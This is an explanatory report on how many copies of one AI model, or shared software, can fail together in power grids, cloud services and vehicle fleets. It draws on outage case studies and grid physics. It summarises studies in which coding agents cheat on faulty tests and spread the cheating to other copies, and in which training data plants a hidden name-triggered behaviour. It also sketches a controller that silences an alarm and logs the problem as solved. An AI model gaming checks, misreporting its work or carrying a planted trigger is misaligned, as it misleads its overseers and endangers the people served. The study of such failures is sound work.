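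With more than two models, one can ask how many independent ones the group is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation (ρ) was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Copies that always answer alike have a ρ of 1, so together they count as one independent vote.

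All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the pairs are ambiguous. Still, in about half of these unanimous errors, the models labeled the pair a contradiction when the majority of people did not, so the ambiguity did not simply scatter their answers.

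The correlations between every pair of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together. For example, three models could be tested on four equally common kinds of question. In one case, all three answer the first kind correctly, and a different pair fails on each of the other kinds, so the three are never all wrong at once. In another case, all three fail on the first kind, and a different single model fails on each of the other kinds, so all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions. In both cases, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter.

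In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from leading systems to small open-weight ones. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model that uses the correlation between every pair predicts only 2.3%. Chen attributes the difference to a cause that affects all the models at once, which pairwise correlations cannot represent. Seventeen is a small number, and an error in the reference answer would also count as a failure of all 67 models. But Chen found a similar pattern in programming tasks, where running the code checks each answer. All the models failed on 7.9% of those tasks.

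Neither a vote nor a supervising program could have prevented these failures, because both can only choose among the models' answers, and every answer was wrong. The same limit would apply to a grid whose main and backup controllers used different language models.

### When copies of one model give different answers

Copies of one model often do not make all the same errors, because their random choices and contexts differ. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At a substation, a copy's context might include local readings, its operator's instructions and notes from earlier work, and any of these can change its decision.

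The reasoning behind Eckhardt and Lee's model still applies, with the copies' random choices taking the place of different programmers. Let q(x) be the probability that a copy fails on input x. If n copies receive x and make their random choices independently, they all fail with probability q(x)ⁿ. The overall probability that all n copies fail is the average of q(x)ⁿ over all inputs, which cannot be calculated from the model's overall error rate alone.

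Suppose a thousand copies of a model receive the same inputs, and each copy gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. If the model always gets the same 1% of inputs wrong, all the copies fail together 1% of the time and all work otherwise. If instead every input has an independent 1% chance of causing an error in each copy, about ten copies are wrong at any moment, and the chance that all thousand fail together is practically zero. An ordinary test that uses each question once would give the model the same score in both cases.

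If an input defeats each copy with probability 0.5, about 500 of the thousand copies will fail, but almost never all of them. Losing half the controllers on a grid at once could also be a disaster, so the probability of total failure can understate the risk.

Repeated tests help to separate these cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models repeatedly on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and they succeeded at least once in every family. But when a model had to be right consistently across repeats and variants, the average fell to 85.8% of families. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the gap between sometimes succeeding and always succeeding was 80 percentage points.

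The best models, then, sometimes succeeded in every one of these families, so several copies facing such a task would probably give a mixture of right and wrong answers. This may not be typical of all failures. The measure combines repeated attempts with changes in the task, so it does not show how much variation comes from random choice alone. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting tasks that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts, which probably favours tasks where performance is erratic.

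Some failures are much more likely to recur across runs and models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tests visual perception, includes eight models' answers to 2,876 items in three separate runs. For 461 items, or 16%, all 24 answers were wrong. Among the counting items, the figure was 62%. Kelly and colleagues also found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and that giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

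Raising the temperature does not reliably make copies differ. Kim and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues, who found that code from one model varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the temperature or the instructions did not solve the problem. Operators may also want less randomness because a controller that always responds the same way is easier to test, but this would reduce the variation that prevents copies from failing together. Contexts can also become more alike, for example if every copy receives the same weather forecast or emergency instructions.

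### Failures too rare to measure

Most of the error rates in these studies are far too high for a grid controller. Operators would reject or soon remove one that got 5% of its decisions wrong. The risk to infrastructure depends on how strongly the rarer failures of deployed controllers overlap. The overlap could be greater than on test questions if testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one model and leaves the shared ones, which Knight and Leveson suggested as one explanation for their results. It could be smaller if the rare failures come from unusual local conditions that few copies meet at the same time.

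As systems become more reliable, it soon becomes impossible to measure directly how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Suppose two controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. An operator who tested the pair for ten years without a joint failure still would not know whether to expect one every million years or every hundred.

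## How a hidden flaw turns into a simultaneous failure

Past outages are the best guide to how identical systems fail together, since testing cannot establish how often they will. A shared flaw first has to get past every check. Its trigger then has to reach many copies before anyone can see the first one fail and repair the rest. Companies have published detailed accounts of several such outages since 2024. None of these outages began with an AI model making a bad decision, though one involved an input file for a machine-learning model.

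### Where shared flaws come from

An AI system contains ordinary code as well as weights, so it can have ordinary coding errors. For instance, Microsoft's Zune 30 music player had a clock routine that worked out the year by subtracting 365 or 366 days at a time. On the 366th day of a leap year, the routine subtracted nothing and looped forever.

A model can also fail without any error in its code if it encounters a situation that was missing from its training data. In spring 2020, when lockdowns closed offices and factories, several grid operators' forecasting models predicted too much electricity demand because they had been trained on earlier years, which contained nothing similar.

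A wrong specification is harder to notice, because the system may be doing exactly what its instructions reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The rules forbade code written only to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of 68 agents given these rules, 4 cheated. In another group of 68, whose instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. The added sentence was true, but it described how the work was checked rather than its purpose. The groups also differed in that the agents given the extra sentence worked alone, while the others belonged to teams whose shared record was still empty.

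Training data can also give a model behaviour that its developer never intended, whether planted by an attacker or inherited from another model. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on harmless-looking lists of numbers. Another copy of the same model had written the lists while instructed to answer everything in German, though they contained no German words. The lists had no effect by themselves. But when the researchers mixed them with ordinary lists, the model answered in German up to 72% of the time when an unrelated question contained a particular name. Without the name, it answered normally. A similar but weaker effect occurred with harmful behaviour, with the share of misaligned answers rising from about 7% to 16%. A developer who inspects each set of training data separately could miss such a flaw, and testers would have no reason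 to try the name that triggers it.

Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that traits pass through such unrelated data only if both models start from the same weights. Companies that adapt one base model and train on each other's output could therefore pass on a hidden trait that would not spread this way to a rival's model built on a different base. But a common base is not always necessary. Clarke and colleagues got a similar result with old-fashioned bird names from a book, data that no other model had written.

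These kinds of flaw also differ in how easy they are to repair. An engineer can find and correct a faulty line of code, or rewrite a bad instruction. Learned behaviour is usually spread across the model's weights, so correcting it tends to require more training and a new round of tests.

### One event that reaches every copy

On 31 December 2008, the last day of a leap year, Zune 30 players around the world froze. Each had its own clock, and all the clocks reached day 366 at about the same time, so the players could fail together without being connected to each other or receiving anything from Microsoft. They worked again the next day, once their batteries had run down and their owners had restarted them.

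Most other events reach systems more slowly or less evenly than a date does. The 2020 lockdowns affected many forecasting models, but they took effect over several weeks and changed demand more in some regions than in others. Operators in regions that locked down later could see what had gone wrong elsewhere.

An event can affect AI copies only through their inputs. A false news report could within seconds reach every copy that trades using the same news service, whereas a heatwave would reach the copies running power grids through different local readings.

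### One update sent to every copy

An update can deliver a flaw, a trigger or both to every copy at once. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon new detection rules without replacing the program. These rules are pattern-matching instructions, separate from Falcon's AI models.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced the flaw in February 2024 with a new type of rule that examines how Windows programs exchange messages. The type's definition listed 21 values to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. For months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to read it.

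The trigger was a new rule that required a specific value in the 21st position. CrowdStrike released it on 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The next time Windows reported a message of the relevant kind, Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

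CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then it had caused more than 8 million Windows machines to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, banks and hospitals owned many of the affected machines. Staff had to repair large numbers by hand because the machines crashed before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working.

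None of CrowdStrike's several checks ran a rule that required a specific 21st value on the 20 values Falcon actually supplied. Its automated tests used twelve cases, all of which accepted anything in the 21st position. The program that validates new rules relied on the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type of rule when it was introduced, but did not repeat the test for each later rule. Several earlier rules had worked without trouble, but none used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence about the flaw. CrowdStrike also sent rules of this kind to all customers at once, without first trying them on a small share of machines.

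Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change the company was introducing gradually. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produces a new list of the features the model uses, and Cloudflare sends the list to every machine in its network. The list normally had about 60 features, and the software that read it had a limit of 200.

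Engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC (Cloudflare, 2025). The query then returned duplicate entries, which pushed the list over the limit. The software couldn't handle an oversized list, so it crashed. The list went to all of Cloudflare's machines, though the company doesn't give their number. Within 25 minutes of the change, visitors to its customers' sites were seeing error pages. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service, names X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining services had recovered by 17:06.

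Cloudflare's engineers were updating the database one part at a time, but this did not contain the damage because each new list went to the whole network, whether it came from an updated part or an old one. The network repeatedly failed and recovered as bad and good lists replaced each other. This pattern made the engineers suspect an attack, as did an unrelated failure of the company's status page, which runs on outside equipment. Checks missed the problem partly because Cloudflare trusted files it had generated itself. It has since promised to check them as strictly as files from customers.

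Cloudflare also ran two versions of its traffic software, and the oversized list affected both. The newer version returned errors. The older one kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked many real people. If an AI controller failed like the older version, its operators might take longer to notice, because it would still be issuing commands.

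### One service on which every copy depends

Copies can stop together even if none has a flaw, because they may all run in one company's data centres or need the same login system or weather feed. Many other companies depend on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest company that rents out computing facilities. Late on 19 October 2025, AWS's DynamoDB database service became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region.

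AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains the database's network addresses. A planning program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program put the lists into effect. AWS had placed the copies in separate locations so that the service could survive the loss of one. That night, one copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the main DynamoDB address, another copy had put a much newer list into effect. The late copy replaced that list with its own outdated one. The other copy then ran a routine clean-up of old lists and deleted the one now in use.

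DynamoDB had no addresses left in the region, and the software could not repair the record by itself. The copies meant to provide protection had caused the failure by interfering with each other. The beta-factor formula has no term for such interference.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. Servers that customers were already renting kept running, but the system that starts new ones had lost its connection with much of the equipment. When DynamoDB returned, that system had so many connections to renew that its attempts expired before they could finish. The outside services affected included the messaging service Signal, which was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

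Some of the dependencies were hard to see in advance. AWS offers a data-analysis service called Redshift in many regions. Customers in all of them temporarily lost one way of running queries because a defect made Redshift contact a login service in Virginia. A power company could have a similar problem if its main and backup controllers were in different regions but both needed the same distant service to start.

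Backups can also fail because they were designed for a different kind of fault. AWS had designed its customer-support site to bypass an internal account service if requests to that service failed. During the outage, the service instead returned invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Similarly, a fallback that takes over only when an AI controller stops responding would not protect a grid from a controller that keeps sending wrong commands.

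### Failures that spread from copy to copy

A crash can spread when the surviving machines have to take over the work of the failed ones. This happened to Microsoft's email service on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) found a hidden defect in the Windows configuration of the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an update had introduced the defect more than three months earlier. Microsoft had tested that update under heavy load, but mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the defect had less effect.

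On the day of the outage, maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, but with the defect it made servers stop responding. The system sent their traffic to servers that were still responding, which had the same defect and now had more traffic to handle. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Engineers could not quickly undo the faulty change because it was months old, and the disruption lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

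AI copies can also influence each other by reading each other's work. In the rest of the experiments, Vaid used the faulty programming tests to study whether cheating spreads this way. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. About four fifths of the agents were copies of a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

When they worked alone, 7% of that model's copies cheated. Vaid then put copies into teams with a shared record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the copies that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

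Catching the cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. After each cheat, the next agent saw a record of the code and the verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% cheated in the final round instead of 30%. Imitation may not explain all of the cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six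 honest teammates fail, with no cheat to copy.

The cheating habit did not last long outside the original setting. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

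These results concern how copies behave, not whether they keep running. Bad conduct spreads when an agent reads another's work and writes something similar. A crashed copy produces no work to imitate, so crashes have to spread another way, such as through the extra traffic at Microsoft. Bad conduct also took several rounds to spread through Vaid's networks, so it is likely to spread more slowly than a faulty update.

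Behavior that spreads from copy to copy could still set up a simultaneous failure. Suppose one copy managing a power grid silences a transformer's overheating alarm by raising the temperature limit, and a shared log records the problem as solved. Other copies read the log and do the same at their own substations. No copy intends harm, and nothing fails at first. But the substations now share a weakness, and the next heatwave could overload many of them in one afternoon.

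### Outages that coincide without a known link

Failures close together in time can have separate causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes the Microsoft outage and several others in the United States that month. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. By 17 November, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had also had outages. The government reported "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked, and the companies had no evidence of a link either.

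The explanations so far differ. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple an internal update. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the FAA's trouble began when a network update caused a reboot and a crash. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to urgent security patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had helped find the weaknesses that the patches were meant to fix. This suggests a looser connection, in which many organisations hurry to install patches in the same few weeks and some of the patches go wrong. But there is no evidence that PHP patches caused the other outages.

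Independent failures also cluster by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that large American organisations had an average of three serious outages a week, all unconnected. About one week in 30 would then have seven or more, and the organisations named here had seven in six days. People also pay more attention to small outages after a big one. To establish a common cause, investigators would have to find the same defect, trigger or failed service behind several of the outages. Most of the organisations have published too little for outsiders to check.

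## Power grids and the services that depend on them

The engineers in those outages had minutes or hours to find the fault. Grid operators have much less time. A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce what customers are using from one second to the next.

### Frequency, inertia and reserves

The generators in most large power stations have heavy rotors, and all the rotors on a grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If a power station fails, the remaining rotors supply the missing power from their kinetic energy, so they slow down. If a large customer disconnects, the rotors speed up. Any device on the grid can therefore detect from the frequency whether there is too little generation or too much.

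Inertia, the rotors' resistance to a change in speed, limits how quickly the frequency moves. Within seconds, reserve power stations and batteries automatically raise their output. If that is not enough, automatic load shedding cuts off whole districts so that the rest of the grid can keep running. In mainland Europe, the reserves cover a sudden loss of 3 GW, load shedding starts below 49 Hz, and operators can hardly avoid a blackout below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz, according to *Frequency Stability Evaluation Criteria for the Synchronous Zone of Continental Europe* (2016) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

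Immediately after a loss of generation, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ΔP / (2HS)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the combined rated power of the spinning generators. H, the inertia constant, is the kinetic energy of the rotors at normal speed divided by S. It is measured in seconds, so H = 4 means the rotors hold enough energy to supply the generators' full output for four seconds. The 2 appears because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so rotors that slow by 1% release about 2% of their energy.

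Suppose a 50 Hz grid has an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, 300 GW of spinning generators and about 300 GW of demand. Losing 3 GW changes the frequency at a rate of 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 300), or about 0.06 Hz per second.

| Power lost | Initial fall in frequency | Time to 49 Hz at that rate | Time to 47.5 Hz at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW (1%) | 0.06 Hz per second | 16 seconds | 40 seconds |
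| 30 GW (10%) | 0.6 Hz per second | 1.6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 60 GW (20%) | 1.25 Hz per second | 0.8 seconds | 2 seconds |

After a 3 GW loss, the reserves would start to slow the fall in frequency well before the 16 seconds were over. After a 30 GW loss, 3 GW of reserves would make little difference. Load shedding would have to start after 1.6 seconds, before anyone in a control room could respond to an alarm. On the European mainland, the first step of load shedding disconnects 5% of total load, according to a draft annex to the European Commission's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016). Two steps of that size would roughly cover the loss, leaving about a tenth of demand unserved, but the rest of the grid could survive. ENTSO-E put the limit at a sudden imbalance of about 20%, and warned that a less severe case might still cause a partial blackout.

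Whether failing AI copies could cause such a loss depends on what they control. If the copies that plan power stations' output stopped sending instructions, the stations would normally hold their last settings, and their speed governors would still correct small changes in frequency. An imbalance between supply and demand would grow over minutes as demand changed. But copies with direct control of solar farms, batteries or car chargers could switch off many gigawatts within a second. A crash could also disturb the grid because the data centres that run the copies would suddenly draw less power.

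### Many devices with the same settings

Controllers much simpler than an advanced AI have already switched off together. Those in the following cases followed fixed rules, such as disconnecting when the grid reached a certain frequency.

According to Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, a German rule from 2005 and 2006 required small generators on the low-voltage grid, including solar systems, to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible then, but by 2012 about 14 GW of German solar capacity had this setting, according to ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012). The German economics ministry (BMWi) estimates in *Grid-related ancillary services* that about 9 GW would have shut down abruptly in bad conditions. Even that is three times what Europe's reserves cover, so on a sunny day a modest surplus of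 power could have become a severe shortage.

In November 2006, the European grid split into three parts. In the part with too much power, the frequency passed 50.2 Hz, wind farms disconnected and reconnected uncontrollably, and some areas came close to collapse. In another part, load shedding cut off almost 19 GW of demand. ENTSO-E judged that the same event would have become a total blackout with the solar capacity of 2012. But the split happened at about ten at night, when solar panels produce nothing, so this judgment holds only for a similar split in daylight.

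Engineers found this flaw before it caused a blackout, but correcting it meant refitting about 315,000 solar systems. One solution in *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by the German standards body FNN, was to give different types of inverter different shutdown frequencies. An inverter converts direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises, which Clean Energy Wire says has been mandatory across Europe since 2018.

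On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 faults on power lines in southern California. Protective equipment cleared the most damaging fault in about 0.04 seconds, but solar farms over a wide area stopped supplying 1,178 MW, even though the fault had not disconnected any of them. The *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), published by NERC, which sets North American grid standards, attributes about 700 MW of the loss to a false frequency reading. The fault briefly distorted the voltage, causing inverters to calculate a frequency of 57 Hz or less and switch off within 10 milliseconds. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that were set to pause when the voltage was abnormal.

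Many manufacturers believed that a NERC standard required an instant shutdown at 57 Hz. The standard only permitted one, and NERC recommended making that clear. Separately designed products thus shared a flaw because their designers had misread the standard in the same way. The products did not respond identically to every fault, however. Only four of the day's 15 faults caused losses, and the smallest loss was 30 MW, though three large plants were already running at reduced output by then.

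The manufacturers added a short delay so that inverters would ignore momentary distortions, but such losses continued. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* records four more in 2024, including one of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units.

Data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid on the evening of 10 July 2024, after a lightning arrester failed on a power line. Automatic switches kept trying to reconnect the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that many nearby data centres had a rule to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay on it until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW.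 The rule protected each data centre's computers, but grid operators had not anticipated that so many would disconnect together. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal.

Two years later it happened again on a larger scale. PJM, whose grid includes Virginia, reports that about 3,800 MW of data centres disconnected on 22 July 2026, also after a routine line fault. The fault itself caused the first 2,970 MW to disconnect. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect, so a common-cause failure had started a cascade. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to write binding standards for such customers, but PJM doesn't expect the rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027.

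These losses were between about 1 and 4 GW, and the grids withstood them. The German rule put more generation at risk, but the frequency never reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day while the rule was in force. A 30 GW loss would require a shared flaw in many more devices, or in one system that controlled them all.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in about 90 seconds. The blackout began with a voltage problem. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without delivering any net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage.

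The flow of power began to oscillate half an hour before the Iberian blackout. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) traces the first oscillation to faulty controls at a single solar plant. Operators damped it and a second one by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence that followed. At 12:32:57 a shutdown near Granada removed 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and almost immediately another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each shutdown raised the voltage further and made other plants disconnect. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss, including smaller ones, at just over 2.5 GW before Iberia fell out of step with the rest of Europe.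 European reserves cover 3 GW, so the lost generation alone does not explain the collapse.

Load shedding started as designed but made matters worse. Bialek explains that customers also absorb reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage again. According to the final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe.

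The blackout had common-cause elements, though it was not a common-cause failure as a whole, since the expert panel found no single root cause. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. The plants that worked this way shared a weakness, because none of them absorbed more when the voltage rose. Spain also let the voltage on its main lines reach 435 kV, while some generators only had to stay connected up to that level, which left many plants with little or no safety margin.

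Other, separate causes included the faulty solar plant, weak voltage support from conventional power stations, and devices that operators had to switch on by hand to absorb reactive power. The shutdowns spread mostly as a cascade.

The plants' settings varied, but this did not help. At least ten shutdowns broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation, and some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Varied settings protect a grid only if the first devices to act reduce the strain on those that remain. This happens in Germany, where solar systems shut down at different frequencies and each one that switches off lowers the frequency for the others. In Spain, each plant that switched off raised the voltage, so the most sensitive plants brought down the rest.

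Portugal, unlike Spain, required renewable plants to help control the voltage. Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own, but Spain's collapse still brought down its grid. Most of France was unaffected because the lines across the border disconnected. A country whose controllers lack the shared flaw may therefore still need to disconnect quickly from a neighbour whose controllers have it.

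### Telecoms, water, payments and traffic

How long other services keep running after a power cut depends on their backups. During the Iberian blackout, public transport, traffic lights, cash machines, electronic payments, and mobile and internet services failed, according to NESO, Britain's grid operator. Hospitals relied on generators. Phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours. Water can flow from raised tanks until they empty, but refilling them usually requires electric pumps. A hospital can run its generators for days if lorries can deliver fuel and the depot has electricity to load them.

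Even a blackout of less than a day can cause deaths. The encyclopaedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists at least seven in Spain, including three members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, probably from a faulty generator.

The services also depend on each other. Shops need a data connection to accept most cards, water companies monitor remote pumps over communication networks, and repair crews need phones and passable roads. In an ordinary blackout, engineers repairing the grid can use the phone network until its batteries run out. If the same AI model ran both the grid and the phone network, and a flaw in it stopped both at once, the engineers would have to work without the phone network from the start.

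A smaller power cut disrupted a fleet of similar automated cars in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity, Ismail reports in *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco’s Traffic* (2025). Traffic signals went dark and mobile networks failed. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped and blocked traffic.

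Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The loss of mobile networks may also have delayed some requests, though Waymo's explanation concerns the backlog.

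Each request was reasonable by itself, but a team that can easily answer scattered questions from 1,000 cars may be overwhelmed if one event makes many of them ask at once. This was only a partial common-cause failure, since many cars still got through. The stopped cars then made recovery harder because some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that workers might have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. Waymo told the fleet to park and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet's software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports.

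### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any, so operators cannot just switch a dead grid back on. In a process called a black start, they begin with a few stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. Each station energises a nearby line and supplies power to start a larger station. Operators then connect customers in small blocks, because each block sharply changes the frequency of such a small grid, or island. Before joining two islands, they have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of the two currents. If a neighbouring grid is still running, they can also use its power to restore the dead grid from the border inward.

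Spain and Portugal used both methods. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring zones. Power Magazine lists obstacles including stations that were difficult to start and solar output that operators could not see or control. Electricity from France and Morocco helped. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight, and Spain had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m., according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

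Restarting a grid would be harder if the failed AI system also ran the restart. Its copies run in data centres that need power, and the grid would need the copies to restore that power. The data centres' own generators could run the copies for a time, but this would help only if the network between the data centres and the power stations still worked. Restoring power to the copies would also not help if the trigger were still present. Copies that failed because of a leap day might work again on 1 March. But if they failed because they could not interpret unusual readings from a failing grid, a grid without power would produce even more unusual readings, and the copies might fail again at every restart.

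A country also could not count on power from its neighbours if they used the same AI model and it had failed there too. It would then have to restart its grid without outside electricity, which is called a black start.

Restarting also depends on constant communication, since a crew that connects too many customers at the wrong moment can make a restarted section of the grid collapse. In Iberia, voice communication failed at local distributors and power stations, although the national operators' own systems kept working. The expert panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have at least 24 hours of backup communication, independent of the public networks. But the backup would not be independent of the failure if the same AI model also managed it.

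A manual restart gets harder the longer it is delayed. Substations use batteries to operate their switches during a blackout, and many of these batteries last less than a day. Once they are flat, crews have to bring a generator to each site before operators can control it remotely again. If engineers spent the first day trying to restore the AI system, they would have to begin a manual restart with fewer working substations and, in many places, no working phones.

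## Vehicle fleets and financial markets

A power station whose AI controller stops sending instructions can usually hold its last settings for a while. A moving car can't safely do that, so driverless cars stop when something goes wrong. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, a stable halt that makes a crash less likely. Trading firms do something similar when they stop sending orders because they distrust their own software. Stopping works well for one car or one firm, but can cause trouble when many stop at once.

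### A safe stop, repeated across a city

Traffic can usually go round one stopped car, but there may be no way round if cars stop in every lane or at several junctions. In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues modelled this using percolation theory, the mathematics of how random gaps break up a network. They estimated that stalling about 20% of the cars in Manhattan at rush hour would divide its streets into areas with no route between them, and that stalling 10% would badly delay emergency vehicles. The paper is about hacking, but a software fault that stopped as many cars would block the streets just as much.

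When many cars stop at once, some also have to wait for help. Suppose a company has 30 remote workers, each of whom needs three minutes to free a car. They could free 100 cars in 12 minutes, but 1,000 would take an hour and 42 minutes. If crews have to go to the cars instead, 20 crews that each need half an hour per car would take two and a half hours to free 100.

Pulling over would keep the lanes clear but require the car to keep driving while something is wrong. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

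### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

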